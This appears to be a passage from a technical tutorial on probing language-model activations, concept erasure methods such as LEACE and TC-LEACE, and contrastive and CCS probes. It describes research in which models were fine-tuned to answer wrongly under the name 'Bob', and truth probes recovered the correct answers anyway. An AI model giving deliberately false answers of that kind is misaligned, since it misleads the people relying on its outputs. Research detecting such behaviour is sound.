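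The subject is also the right unit of sampling. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 20 new subjects with 50 sentences each. The probe classifies every sentence correctly for 18 subjects, but for the other two it labels every sentence "afraid" and scores 50%. Overall accuracy is 95%, and treating the 1,000 sentences as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 96%. But the probe worked for 18 of the 20 subjects, and the interval for that proportion is about 68% to 99%. Someone who wants to use the probe on a new subject needs the wider interval. Writing more sentences about the same 20 subjects would hardly narrow it.

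A held-out test also supports conclusions only about the kind of subject it holds out. A probe that works for new occupations may fail on "I", or on the other speaker in a conversation. A milder version of the problem occurs when the held-out subjects resemble the training subjects. For example, a test on "physician" is easy if the training data include "doctor".

### Truth probes across Alice and Bob

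Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The target was whether a statement or answer is true, and the nuisance was a name in the prompt. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, Bob's sum was the true sum with its first digit increased by one.

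The researchers trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on activations from Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output normally agree on Alice's prompts, so a probe trained there could learn to read either one. Because the two often differ on Bob's prompts, the test shows which one the probe learned.

Each probe was scored by how much of a gap in AUC it recovered. The gap ran from 0.53, for probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, to 0.89, for probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Probes that used labels recovered between 73% and 89% of the gap, and two methods that worked largely without labels recovered 66% each. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, which reads the activations for the same question with each of the two possible answers attached, recovered the most, at 89%.

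In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's difficult ones. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts recovered 98% of the gap on difficult questions. So almost all of the information was available in Bob's prompts, and the probes trained on Alice's easy questions missed some of it because the name and the difficulty had changed.

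The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer under both names, while some on later layers tracked what the model was about to output. Accuracy on Alice's questions did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of probe, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe's margin over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule requires no data from Bob.

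*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, which is a recurrent model rather than a transformer like most language models. Probes again recovered correct answers to Bob's difficult questions, with an AUC above 0.70, and methods that didn't use labels did worse.

These results are good evidence that a truth probe can transfer to a context in which the model's answers are wrong. They are weaker evidence about names in general, because each model was fine-tuned with only two names, each deliberately given a different behaviour. The result holds across the 96 models and across subject areas, but it hasn't been tested on a third name.

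### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even a probe that works on every new subject shows only that the information is available. In the four-point example, suppose the model's next layer uses only the first coordinate. The probe with weights (0, 1) would still identify fear perfectly from the second coordinate, which has no effect on the model's output. Similarly, a probe could recover subject identity without error even if the model doesn't use it.

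Testing whether the model uses a factor requires changing the activations. Mallen and colleagues reflected each activation along a probe's direction, which turns a high probe score into a low one and vice versa, and checked whether the model's answers changed. Difference-of-means directions affected the answers much more than logistic regression directions did, consistent with Marks and Tegmark's earlier result.

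The four points suggest one reason. Subtracting 2a from the frightened nurse at (6, 1) gives (4, −1), where the calm nurse is. If we instead move the frightened nurse along the better probe's direction, (0, 1), until its score matches the calm nurse's, it ends up at (6, −1), where there is no sentence.

In the experiment on Alice and Bob, the interventions had relatively little effect in the middle layers, even though the difference-of-means probes transferred best there. The model may make little use of those directions. Another explanation, offered by Mallen and colleagues, is that altered activations are unlike anything the model normally processes and cause errors that grow through the remaining layers.

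## Removing a nuisance direction without training

Averages and linear algebra are often enough to remove a nuisance factor from activations. The methods range from subtracting a mean to applying a map that provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the nuisance on the data used to compute the map. None needs a contrastive loss, but all can damage information about the target when the target and nuisance are correlated.

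### Subtracting subject means

The simplest method is to subtract each subject's mean activation. In the four-point example from the previous section, the nurse's mean is (5, 0) and the thief's is (−5, 0). After subtraction, both frightened sentences are at (1, 1) and both calm ones are at (−1, −1). A similarity search now groups the sentences by fear, and the difference of means classifies all four correctly.

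Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that Marks and Tegmark tested, uses the same step to remove a prompt template. It presents each statement twice, once with each of two answers attached, and subtracts the mean activation for each answer. Without this step, a probe could detect which answer was attached rather than whether it was true.

Mean subtraction requires the subject's label for every sentence, including the ones a probe will later classify. It also requires sentences about each subject in both states. If a researcher only has sentences in which a surgeon is frightened, subtracting their mean activation removes the fear component along with the surgeon component.

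Using the true label in the edit can also add information about that label to the activations. Suppose one entry of the activation always takes whole-number values, with an average of 0.3 for the nurse and 0.6 for the thief. Subtracting each subject's average leaves decimals that identify the subject. EleutherAI's *oracle leace*, a blog post about a more elaborate label-dependent method, warns that this effect may make the concept easier for nonlinear methods to recover after the edit, even though linear methods cannot recover it at all.

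### Projecting out a direction

Once a researcher has computed a projection, they can apply it without knowing the subject's label. Given a direction u of length 1, the projection replaces each activation x with x − (x·u)u, which sets the component along u to zero. The nurse's and thief's means differ along (1, 0), and projecting out that direction sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). The frightened sentences are then at (0, 1) and the calm ones at (0, −1). The same map removes a surgeon's offset of (20, 0), but not an offset of (0, 3).

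The choice of direction matters. One option is to train a probe to identify the subject and project its weights out of the activations. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, repeats this with linear classifiers, training each new one on what remains, until they can no longer predict the nuisance.

This can go wrong, as it does in the four-point example. The subject classifier with the widest margin has weights proportional to (4, −1), because the closest nurse and thief sentences are the calm nurse at (4, −1) and the frightened thief at (−4, 1). Projecting out that direction moves both to the origin, so no probe can distinguish the calm one from the frightened one. Some subject information also remains, because the frightened nurse and the calm thief are still on opposite sides of the origin. A second round removes the only remaining dimension and leaves all four sentences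 at the same point.

Real activations have many more dimensions, so the damage is less complete, but it can still be large. *LEACE* (2023) compares INLP with a more exact method for removing a word's part of speech, which has 18 possible values, from the activations of BERT, an early language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while the more exact method removed 17. After INLP, a classifier could still identify the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

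The choice of method also affected the conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech. When the researchers edited one layer at a time and measured how well BERT filled in missing words, INLP did the most damage at layer 6. The other method had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, which can disrupt a model for many reasons, so its result is poor evidence about parts of speech in particular.

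### Linear guardedness

To say exactly when removal has succeeded, let z be the subject's label, written as numbers, and let r(x) be the activation after editing. The edited activations *linearly guard* the subject if they have zero covariance with the label:

**Cov(r(x), z) = 0**

*LEACE* proves that this condition holds if and only if every subject has the same mean activation. It also proves that both conditions are equivalent to a third, that no linear predictor of the subject has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression.

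If all subjects have the same mean activation, no linear predictor of the subject does better than a constant under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output for one subject, such as the nurse, is its output at that subject's mean activation. Replacing the varied outputs with their average cannot increase the expected loss, and when the means are equal, this replacement gives every subject the same output. Conversely, if the means differ, some small change in the weights away from zero lowers the logistic loss.

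This explains why the two projections above gave different results. For a linear map P, guardedness requires PΣxz = 0, where Σxz is the covariance between the activations and the labels. In the four-point example, Σxz is (5, 0), so P must map that vector to zero. Projecting out the difference between the subject means does this, but projecting out the probe's weights, (4, −1), does not.

The guarantee covers linear predictors on the data used to compute the map. A linear probe trained and scored on those data after the edit will perform at chance by construction, so its score is not evidence that the edit works on new sentences.

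### The LEACE map

Many maps satisfy the condition, including one that sends every activation to zero. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is the affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For activations centred on zero, the map is

**P = I − W⁺(WΣxz)(WΣxz)⁺W**

Its factors, in the order in which they act on an activation, are:

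- W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. It rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction and different coordinates are uncorrelated.
- (WΣxz)(WΣxz)⁺ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the subject in the whitened space. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which does the job of an inverse for matrices that may not have one.
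- W⁺ undoes the whitening.
- I is the identity matrix, so the map subtracts the result of these steps from the original activation.

If the activations are not centred, one subtracts their overall mean before applying P and adds it back afterwards.

Whitening turns the four points into the corners of a square. Rotating the square doesn't affect the result, so we can take the whitened coordinates to be (x₁ − x₂)/5, which is +1 for the nurse and −1 for the thief, and x₂, which is +1 for afraid and −1 for calm. LEACE removes the first coordinate and then undoes the whitening, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₂, x₂). Both "afraid" sentences move to (1, 1), and both "calm" sentences move to (−1, −1).

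The orthogonal projection (0, x₂) also guards the subject, but it changes the data more, with a mean squared change of 26 compared with 25 for LEACE. It also removes the part of fear that lies along the first axis, which reduces the distance between frightened and calm sentences from about 2.8 units to 2, while LEACE preserves the full distance.

LEACE in effect estimates the subject from the activation by linear regression, then subtracts the part of the activation that this estimate linearly predicts. In the example the estimate is perfect, so the result matches mean subtraction. Unlike mean subtraction, LEACE needs subject labels only to compute the map.

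*LEACE* also applies the map at every layer of language models as they run. Each layer's map must be computed from activations already changed by the edits to earlier layers, because otherwise the concept may reappear. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random dimensions had no measurable effect. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, so an experiment using only that method would have overstated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

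### When fear and subject are correlated

The four-point example has equal numbers of sentences in each cell of the grid. Suppose instead that 45% of the sentences are about a frightened nurse, 45% about a calm thief, 5% about a frightened thief and 5% about a calm nurse. The correlation between fear and subject is then 0.8.

The covariance with the subject changes from (5, 0) to (5.8, 0.8). The additional (0.8, 0.8) comes from fear, which now covaries with the subject because the nurse is usually afraid. Erasing the new direction therefore removes part of the target.

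An orthogonal projection leaves each sentence with one value, its position along the remaining line. With balanced data, that value was 1 for both frightened sentences. Now it is about 0.17 for the frightened nurse and 1.54 for the frightened thief. The calm thief and the calm nurse have the negatives of these values, respectively. LEACE puts all four sentences on the line x₁ = x₂, with the frightened ones at 0.2 and 1.8 and the calm ones at −1.8 and −0.2.

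A threshold of zero still classifies the four points correctly, but noise now causes more errors. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, the threshold misclassifies about 2% of sentences at a distance of 1 and about 37% of those at a distance of 0.17, where nine in ten sentences lie.

Estimating the direction on balanced data solves this problem. If every cell contains some sentences, a researcher can give each cell equal weight when computing the means and covariances. This restores the direction (5, 0), and the resulting map also works on the unbalanced sentences. If the data contain no sentences about frightened thieves or calm nurses, weighting cannot help, and the researcher has to write some.

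*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in other neural networks, where methods for removing a correlated concept also remove some of the features that the main task needs. *LEACE* reports a mild case in short biographies, where gender and profession are correlated. Erasing gender from BERT's representations reduced the accuracy of a profession classifier from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly, from 0.198 to 0.084.

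Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 0.158. Equal overall means for women and men therefore don't guarantee equal treatment within a profession. In the fear example, too, the subject of a frightened sentence can still be identified after erasure, because the nurse is at 0.2 and the thief at 1.8.

### A check that needs no subject labels

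A researcher who hasn't labelled the nuisance, or doesn't know what it is, can still run a quick check by computing the difference of means for the target twice, first on the original activations and then after removing the main axis of variation within each class. If the two directions have a cosine similarity near 1, that axis hardly affects the target direction. If the similarity is low, the original direction contains a large component of something that varies within both the fearful and the calm sentences.

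For the balanced set of four points, the original direction is (1, 1). The sentences within each state vary only along the first axis, and removing that axis leaves (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the original direction. In the correlated data, the difference of means points along (5, 1) because it includes much of the difference between the subjects, and the similarity falls to about 0.20.

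The check cannot show that the component is harmful. The frightened sentences might vary mainly in the intensity of fear, which a researcher may want to keep. A cutoff that works for one target and model may also fail for another, so the final choice between the two directions should depend on a held-out-subject test.

### Keeping the covariance with the target

SPLINCE, which its first version called SPLICE, tries to remove a correlated nuisance without weakening the target. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second constraint to linear guardedness. If y is the target's label, the map must satisfy

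**Cov(Px, z) = 0 and Cov(Px, y) = Cov(x, y)**

The first equation removes the linear signal for the subject, and the second preserves the covariance with fear exactly. This is possible as long as the two covariances don't point along the same line. With balanced data in the four-point example, LEACE already meets both conditions, so the two methods give the same map. With the correlated data they differ:

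| Sentence | Share of data | Orthogonal projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened nurse | 45% | 0.17 | (0.2, 0.2) | (2.8, 0.6) |
| Frightened thief | 5% | 1.54 | (1.8, 1.8) | (25, 5) |
| Calm nurse | 5% | −1.54 | (−1.8, −1.8) | (−25, −5) |
| Calm thief | 45% | −0.17 | (−0.2, −0.2) | (−2.8, −0.6) |

SPLINCE produces much larger values than the other two methods, but this doesn't make fear easier to read, because SPLINCE stretches the remaining line and any noise by the same factor. The frightened thief is nine times as far from the origin as the frightened nurse under all three methods.

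The *kernel* of a projection is the set of vectors it sends to zero. Theorem 2 of the SPLINCE paper shows that, in general, if two projections have the same kernel, unregularised linear classifiers refitted to optimality after each will make the same predictions. After a projection P, a classifier with weights v scores an activation x as v·(Px), which equals (Pᵀv)·x, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns exchanged. As v varies, Pᵀv takes every value orthogonal to the kernel and no others, so the same set of scores is available after either projection.

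A researcher who plans to refit a linear probe thus has little reason to prefer SPLINCE to LEACE. The theorem doesn't apply to regularised probes, though, because they penalise large weights and are therefore sensitive to stretching. It also doesn't apply when the activations are used by something that won't be refitted, such as a language model's fixed later layers or a similarity search, which has no weights to refit. The second constraint can make a difference in these cases, but SPLINCE can also distort distances. In the table, it places the frightened thief more than 20 units from the frightened nurse, compared with 10 in the original activations.

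### Erasing the subject within each state

SPLINCE and LEACE both make the subject unpredictable over the whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong goal when target and nuisance are correlated. If the nurse is usually afraid, fear helps predict the subject. To prevent this, an eraser must either destroy the linear signal for fear or add a compensating difference between subjects in the same state.

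The argument follows from splitting the covariance into two parts. In the correlated example,

**(5.8, 0.8) = (1.8, 0) + (4, 0.8)**

The first part comes from differences between subjects in the same state. The second arises because the two states have different mean activations and different proportions of nurses. Linear guardedness requires the two parts to sum to zero after editing. As long as the average frightened sentence and the average calm one still have different activations after editing, the second part is nonzero, so the first must cancel it. That is why LEACE left the frightened nurse at 0.2 and the frightened thief at 1.8. SPLINCE has the same problem because it is designed to keep the target signal.

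He et al. propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes only the covariance between activation and nuisance within each target class. Computing the map requires labels for both factors, but it can then be applied to unlabeled activations. In the correlated example, it maps both frightened sentences to (5, 1) and both calm ones to (−5, −1). Fear is then easy to read from the activations, but the subject can't be read among sentences in the same state. Across the whole dataset, the subject can still be predicted from the edited activations 90% of the time, the same accuracy as predicting it from the state alone.

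The result also shows a limit to what researchers can learn about the model from TC-LEACE. Much of the distance between (5, 1) and (−5, −1) comes from the correlation in the data, since fear itself adds only (1, 1). Someone who wants to know how the model represents fear should use balanced data instead.

The researchers tested the method on image embeddings, the vectors that vision models produce for whole images. In their medical example, the target was a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. For RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, the results on new patients were as follows, with all values as AUC:

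| Measurement | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, best available probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss in reading the diagnosis and left about as much information about the tube as LEACE did. The last row, which includes a small neural network, shows that neither method removes all the information a nonlinear probe can recover. SPLINCE differed from LEACE by at most 0.009 for refitted linear probes, as expected from Theorem 2.

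Subtracting the mean difference between images with and without a tube was worse, because a neural network could then identify the tube within each diagnosis better than on the original embeddings, with AUC higher by 0.066 to 0.142 across three models. An extreme version of the fear example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations contain fear but nothing about the subject, so a frightened sentence is at (1, 1) whoever it is about. In the correlated data, the nurse's mean is (0.8, 0.8) and the thief's is (−0.8, −0.8). Subtracting these means puts the frightened nurse at (0.2, 0.2) and the frightened thief at (1.8, 1.8), which creates a subject difference that wasn't there. LEACE would avoid this, but only by removing fear completely.

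These problems mostly disappear when the correlation is weak. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and most pairs were weakly associated. TC-LEACE helped mainly with the most strongly associated third of the pairs. It was slightly worse than LEACE for the weakest third, and its overall advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ordinary LEACE is therefore a reasonable first choice for a balanced grid of sentences.

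### Results on document embeddings

The study by Fan and colleagues is closer to the problem of reading a target from text. Besides the multilingual search mentioned earlier, they tested whether erasing a document's source helps group documents by topic. They used ten embedding models and texts from three sources: newspaper articles, summaries of bills in the US Congress, and executive orders. Human coders had assigned them to 21 policy topics.

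The researchers computed a LEACE map from the embeddings and source labels, applied it, and grouped the documents into 21 clusters with a standard algorithm. They measured purity, which is higher when the documents in each cluster share a topic. With all three sources combined, purity rose for every model, for example from 0.334 to 0.481 for MPNet. With only newspaper articles and executive orders, however, purity for E5-small rose only from 0.289 to 0.290.

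The computation never used the topic labels, so the topic information must already have been in the original embeddings, as with the multilingual search. The researchers computed the map from the same documents they then clustered or searched. That suits a fixed archive, but it doesn't show how well the map removes source information from documents added later.

Fan and colleagues also applied the maps to unrelated datasets from a standard benchmark for text embeddings and found no loss of performance. This suggests that the edit leaves most other information usable, but it is weaker evidence that a target correlated with the nuisance remains usable. The researchers note that erasure can distort the content when content and source are related, and that it doesn't remove unlabeled nuisance factors.

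### Many subjects with few sentences each

Document source and language each had only a few values in these tests, but subject identity may have hundreds, which makes erasure harder in two ways.

The number of directions to remove grows with the number of subjects. The means of k subjects differ along at most k − 1 directions, so LEACE removes up to 199 dimensions for 200 subjects. A 4,096-dimensional activation still has 3,897 dimensions left, but each additional direction removed may contain part of the target.

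Second, each direction depends on an average over the sentences about one subject. Averages over thousands of sentences are precise, and *LEACE* used millions of tokens to estimate the part-of-speech directions in language models. With 200 subjects and five sentences for each, much of the difference between two subjects' means will be noise from those particular sentences. The dataset then has only 1,000 sentences in 4,096 dimensions, so Cover's result implies that a linear predictor could identify every subject by chance. LEACE will make the subject unpredictable on these sentences, but it may remove largely irrelevant directions and leave the subject readable in new sentences.

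The chest X-rays are a small example of this problem. Very few patients had a tube but no collapsed lung, so TC-LEACE had to estimate one of its directions from about 100 images in 768 dimensions. On new images without a collapsed lung, a linear probe still identified the tube with an AUC of 0.651. When the researchers computed the map on the same embeddings they tested, the probe was close to chance. He et al. also show that for a strong nuisance signal, the squared difference between the groups' means that remains on new data grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so doubling the examples should roughly halve it.

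The map removes the offset of an unseen subject, such as a surgeon, only to the extent that the offset lies along directions in which the training subjects already differed. Adding more sentences about the training subjects is therefore not enough. If subjects vary mainly in a few shared ways, such as occupation or grammatical person, a moderate number of varied subjects may cover most of that variation. A researcher can test this by computing the map on some subjects, applying it to others, and training a fresh probe to tell the new subjects apart, with separate sentences for training and scoring. If the new subjects remain easy to distinguish however many training subjects the researcher adds, linear erasure has not removed subject identity in general.

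## What a contrastive objective does to a representation

In contrastive training, a researcher chooses which pairs of sentences should have similar vectors and which should not, then trains a head, a small map on top of the frozen activations, to produce such vectors. The loss has no term for the subject, so the choice of pairs determines whether the head discards subject identity. To erase subject identity directly, the researcher would label the subjects and compute which directions to remove.

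### The InfoNCE loss

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss, as a classification problem. Given one item, the *anchor*, the task is to pick its partner, the *positive*, from a set that also contains randomly drawn items, the *negatives*. In the form given in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), the loss for one anchor is

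**L = −log [ exp(s(u, v₀)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(s(u, vᵢ)/τ) ]**

- u is the head's output for the anchor.
- v₀ is its output for the positive, and v₁ to v_K are its outputs for the K negatives.
- s is cosine similarity.
- The sum runs over all the candidates, from i = 0 to K.
- τ is the *temperature*, a positive number. A smaller τ magnifies differences in similarity.

The fraction converts the similarities into a probability for the positive, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training lowers the average loss over many anchors.

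In the four-point example, where the subject dominates the activations, this loss falls sharply when the head removes the subject. The anchor is the frightened nurse at (6, 1), the positive is the frightened thief at (−4, 1), and the only negative is the calm nurse at (4, −1). The anchor's cosine similarity is −0.917 with the positive and 0.917 with the negative, so at a temperature of 0.1 the loss is log(1 + e^18.34), or about 18.3. Giving the two candidates equal probability would produce a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the head drops the first coordinate, which encodes the subject, the three vectors become (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The similarities are then 1 and −1, and the loss falls to about two billionths.

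### The supervised contrastive loss

InfoNCE allows one positive per anchor, but in labelled data many items can share the anchor's label. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, extended the loss to use all of them:

**Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]**

- i is the anchor, and zᵢ is the head's output for it, scaled to length 1 so that dot products equal cosine similarities.
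- P(i) is the set of other items in the batch with the anchor's label, and |P(i)| is their number. The outer sum runs over this set.
- A(i) is the set of all other items in the batch, whatever their label. The inner sum runs over this set.
- τ is the temperature, as before.

The loss averages over the positives after taking the logarithm. When Khosla and colleagues averaged first instead, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

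Applied unchanged to the fear sentences, this loss also treats other sentences about the frightened nurse as positives. These positives do nothing to remove subject identity because they already lie close to the anchor. A researcher who wants to suppress the subject can restrict the positive set P(i) to sentences about other subjects.

### How the pairs determine what the head keeps

The 2018 paper also shows that an ideal head's score for each candidate estimates how much more likely the candidate is to be the anchor's partner than to be a random draw. Suppose the anchor is a frightened sentence and its partner is a frightened sentence about a randomly chosen subject. If half of all sentences are frightened, each of them is twice as likely to be the partner as to be a random draw, and a calm sentence is never the partner. The ratio is therefore 2 for every frightened sentence and 0 for every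 calm one, so the ideal score does not depend on the subject.

Other pairs lead to other results. The table again uses the frightened nurse as the anchor, with a temperature of 0.1 and no head.

| Positive | Negative | Loss | What solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened thief | Calm nurse | 18.3 | Fear |
| Frightened thief | Calm thief | 0.36 | Fear |
| Calm nurse | Frightened thief | about 0 | Subject identity |
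| Frightened nurse, reworded | Calm thief | about 0 | Fear or subject identity |

The first row has the right pairs for suppressing the subject because the positive shares the anchor's target but not its subject, while the negative shares its subject but not its target. Such a negative is called *hard* because it starts close to the anchor. The second row's task also requires fear, but training on it is slower. In the gradient that Khosla and colleagues derive, the pull towards a single positive is proportional to one minus the positive's current probability. That difference is almost 1 in the first row and about 0.30 in the second.

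The third row swaps the first row's positive and negative, so training would preserve subject identity and suppress fear. The fourth row resembles unsupervised contrastive learning, where the positive is an altered copy of the anchor. Subject identity alone is enough to match the anchor to its positive, so training doesn't push the head to discard it.

The same applies to unlabelled properties. If every frightened sentence in the training set is longer than every calm one, length also identifies the positive, and the head may learn length instead of fear.

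### The linear case has a closed-form solution

A linear head with a single output scores each activation h as w·h. Replacing the exponentials in the loss with squares lets us solve for w exactly.

Pulling positives together means making the average squared difference between their scores small. That average is wᵀSw, where S is the covariance of the differences within positive pairs, with each pair counted in both orders so that the mean difference is zero. Setting w to zero would minimise it trivially, so something must also push other pairs apart. Fixing the variance of the scores over the whole dataset does this. If Σ is the covariance of the activations, the problem is to

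**minimise wᵀSw subject to wᵀΣw = 1**

With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

**Sw = λΣw**

This is a generalised eigenproblem, which standard software solves directly. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that λ equals wᵀSw, the quantity to minimise, so the best w is the eigenvector with the smallest λ.

In the four-point example, both positive pairs differ by (10, 0), so S has 100 in its top-left entry and zeros elsewhere. Σ has variances of 26 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The eigenvalues are 0 and 4:

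- For λ = 0, w = (0, 1). The two frightened sentences both score 1 and the two calm ones both score −1.
- For λ = 4, w = (0.2, −0.2). Both nurse sentences score 1 and both thief sentences score −1. LEACE, the linear eraser from the previous section, removed this same coordinate.

In general, λ = 2(1 − ρ), where λ is a direction's eigenvalue and ρ is the correlation between paired sentences' scores on that direction. The paired scores agree when λ is near 0, are roughly uncorrelated when it is near 2, and are nearly opposite when it is near 4.

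A head with several outputs also uses the eigenvectors with the next smallest eigenvalues. The same directions minimise the *spectral contrastive loss*, −2E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²], where E denotes an average, x⁺ is a positive and x⁻ is an independent draw. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses this loss for its theory. For a linear f and centred activations, completing the square shows that the optimal head keeps the directions with the largest positive ρ, up to its number of outputs, and drops any with a negative ρ.

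The result is also close to Fisher's linear discriminant, a much older method that multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within states. If the positive pairs are random pairs of sentences in the same state, S is twice that covariance, and the solution is Fisher's discriminant. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in the four-point example, this gives weights of about (0.01, 1).

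Gradient training therefore adds little when the head is linear. InfoNCE weights hard pairs more heavily than the quadratic version does, so it can produce a somewhat different direction. But both are optimized over the same set of linear maps, and a researcher can find a good one in a single calculation without tuning a temperature, batch size or learning rate.

### What a nonlinear head can and cannot add

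The argument for training a nonlinear head depends on cases that no linear map can handle. In the earlier example where fear moved the nurse and the thief in opposite directions, the frightened sentences were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the calm ones at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No line can separate the two states, but a head that multiplies the two coordinates outputs 1 for both frightened sentences and −1 for both calm ones.

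Even so, no head over frozen activations can add information about the target. This is the data-processing inequality from information theory. The head and a classifier that reads fear from its output together form a classifier of the original activations, so the best possible classifier of the activations is at least as accurate as the best possible classifier of the head's output.

In practice, training a head can still let a linear probe or a similarity search use information that it could not use before, and can help a classifier that has few labelled examples. But if neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe can detect fear in the activations of new subjects, a contrastive head is unlikely to recover it.

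### Contrast-consistent search

A method that trains a probe on contrast pairs gives some evidence about whether the pairs or the loss matter more. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model represents as true without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from the mean-subtracted activations described earlier, x⁺ for a question with "Yes" attached and x⁻ for the same question with "No". It then trains a linear probe that outputs a probability p that each version is true, with the loss

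**[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²**

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, for confidence, is small when at least one of them is near zero. Without it, the probe could reach zero loss by giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Unlike InfoNCE, the CCS loss has no positives and pushes the two members of a pair to opposite values. Burns and colleagues found that CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. They left a sixth model out of the average because it had trained on most of the data. They also tried to mislead one model, UnifiedQA, by putting wrongly answered questions before each prompt. The accuracy of its own answers fell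 from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%.

### Whether the pairs or the loss did the work

Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which subtracts the two activations in each pair and takes the direction along which these differences vary most. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier analysis in which this method reached 97% to 98% of CCS's accuracy, and the paper's own experiments largely support this. The consistency loss therefore seems to contribute little once the pairs exist.

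The variance of a difference explains the similarity:

**Var(x⁺ − x⁻) = Var(x⁺) + Var(x⁻) − 2Cov(x⁺, x⁻)**

This is large along any direction where the scores are spread out and the two versions of a question move in opposite ways, so the simple method favours roughly the same properties as the confidence and consistency terms.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the confidence and consistency terms of CCS separately on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. On five datasets where CCS worked well, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. They found that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. A direction with almost no variance is trivially consistent, because every probability along it is close to 0.5.

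They therefore argue that consistency should be measured relative to variance. One of their two versions adds the activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these sums vary least compared with the activations themselves. This has the same form as Sw = λΣw, with sums in place of differences because the two members should be opposites. The solution doesn't depend on a random starting point. Its accuracy almost exactly matched CCS's on the datasets where CCS was reliable, and mostly fell between CCS's best and worst runs on the others.

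The choice of direction still matters when another feature varies more than the target. At the full stop after the statement, the simplest method, taking the direction of greatest difference, scored only 51% to 56% on three datasets, even though the pairs were good enough for CCS and both eigenproblem methods to score 92% to 99%. For statements about cities, the direction of second-greatest difference would have scored 97%.

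The eigenvalues also show whether the pairs isolate a single feature. In one dataset of product reviews, one eigenvalue stood well apart from the rest. In COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, two stood out, and the top direction followed sentiment. For "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. A researcher can run the same check on fear pairs before training a head, by looking for small eigenvalues of Sw = λΣw. Several near zero would suggest that partners share more than fear.

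### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without detecting knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a probe has zero loss if it assigns probability 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. They don't prove that a linear probe can express this function or that training would find it.

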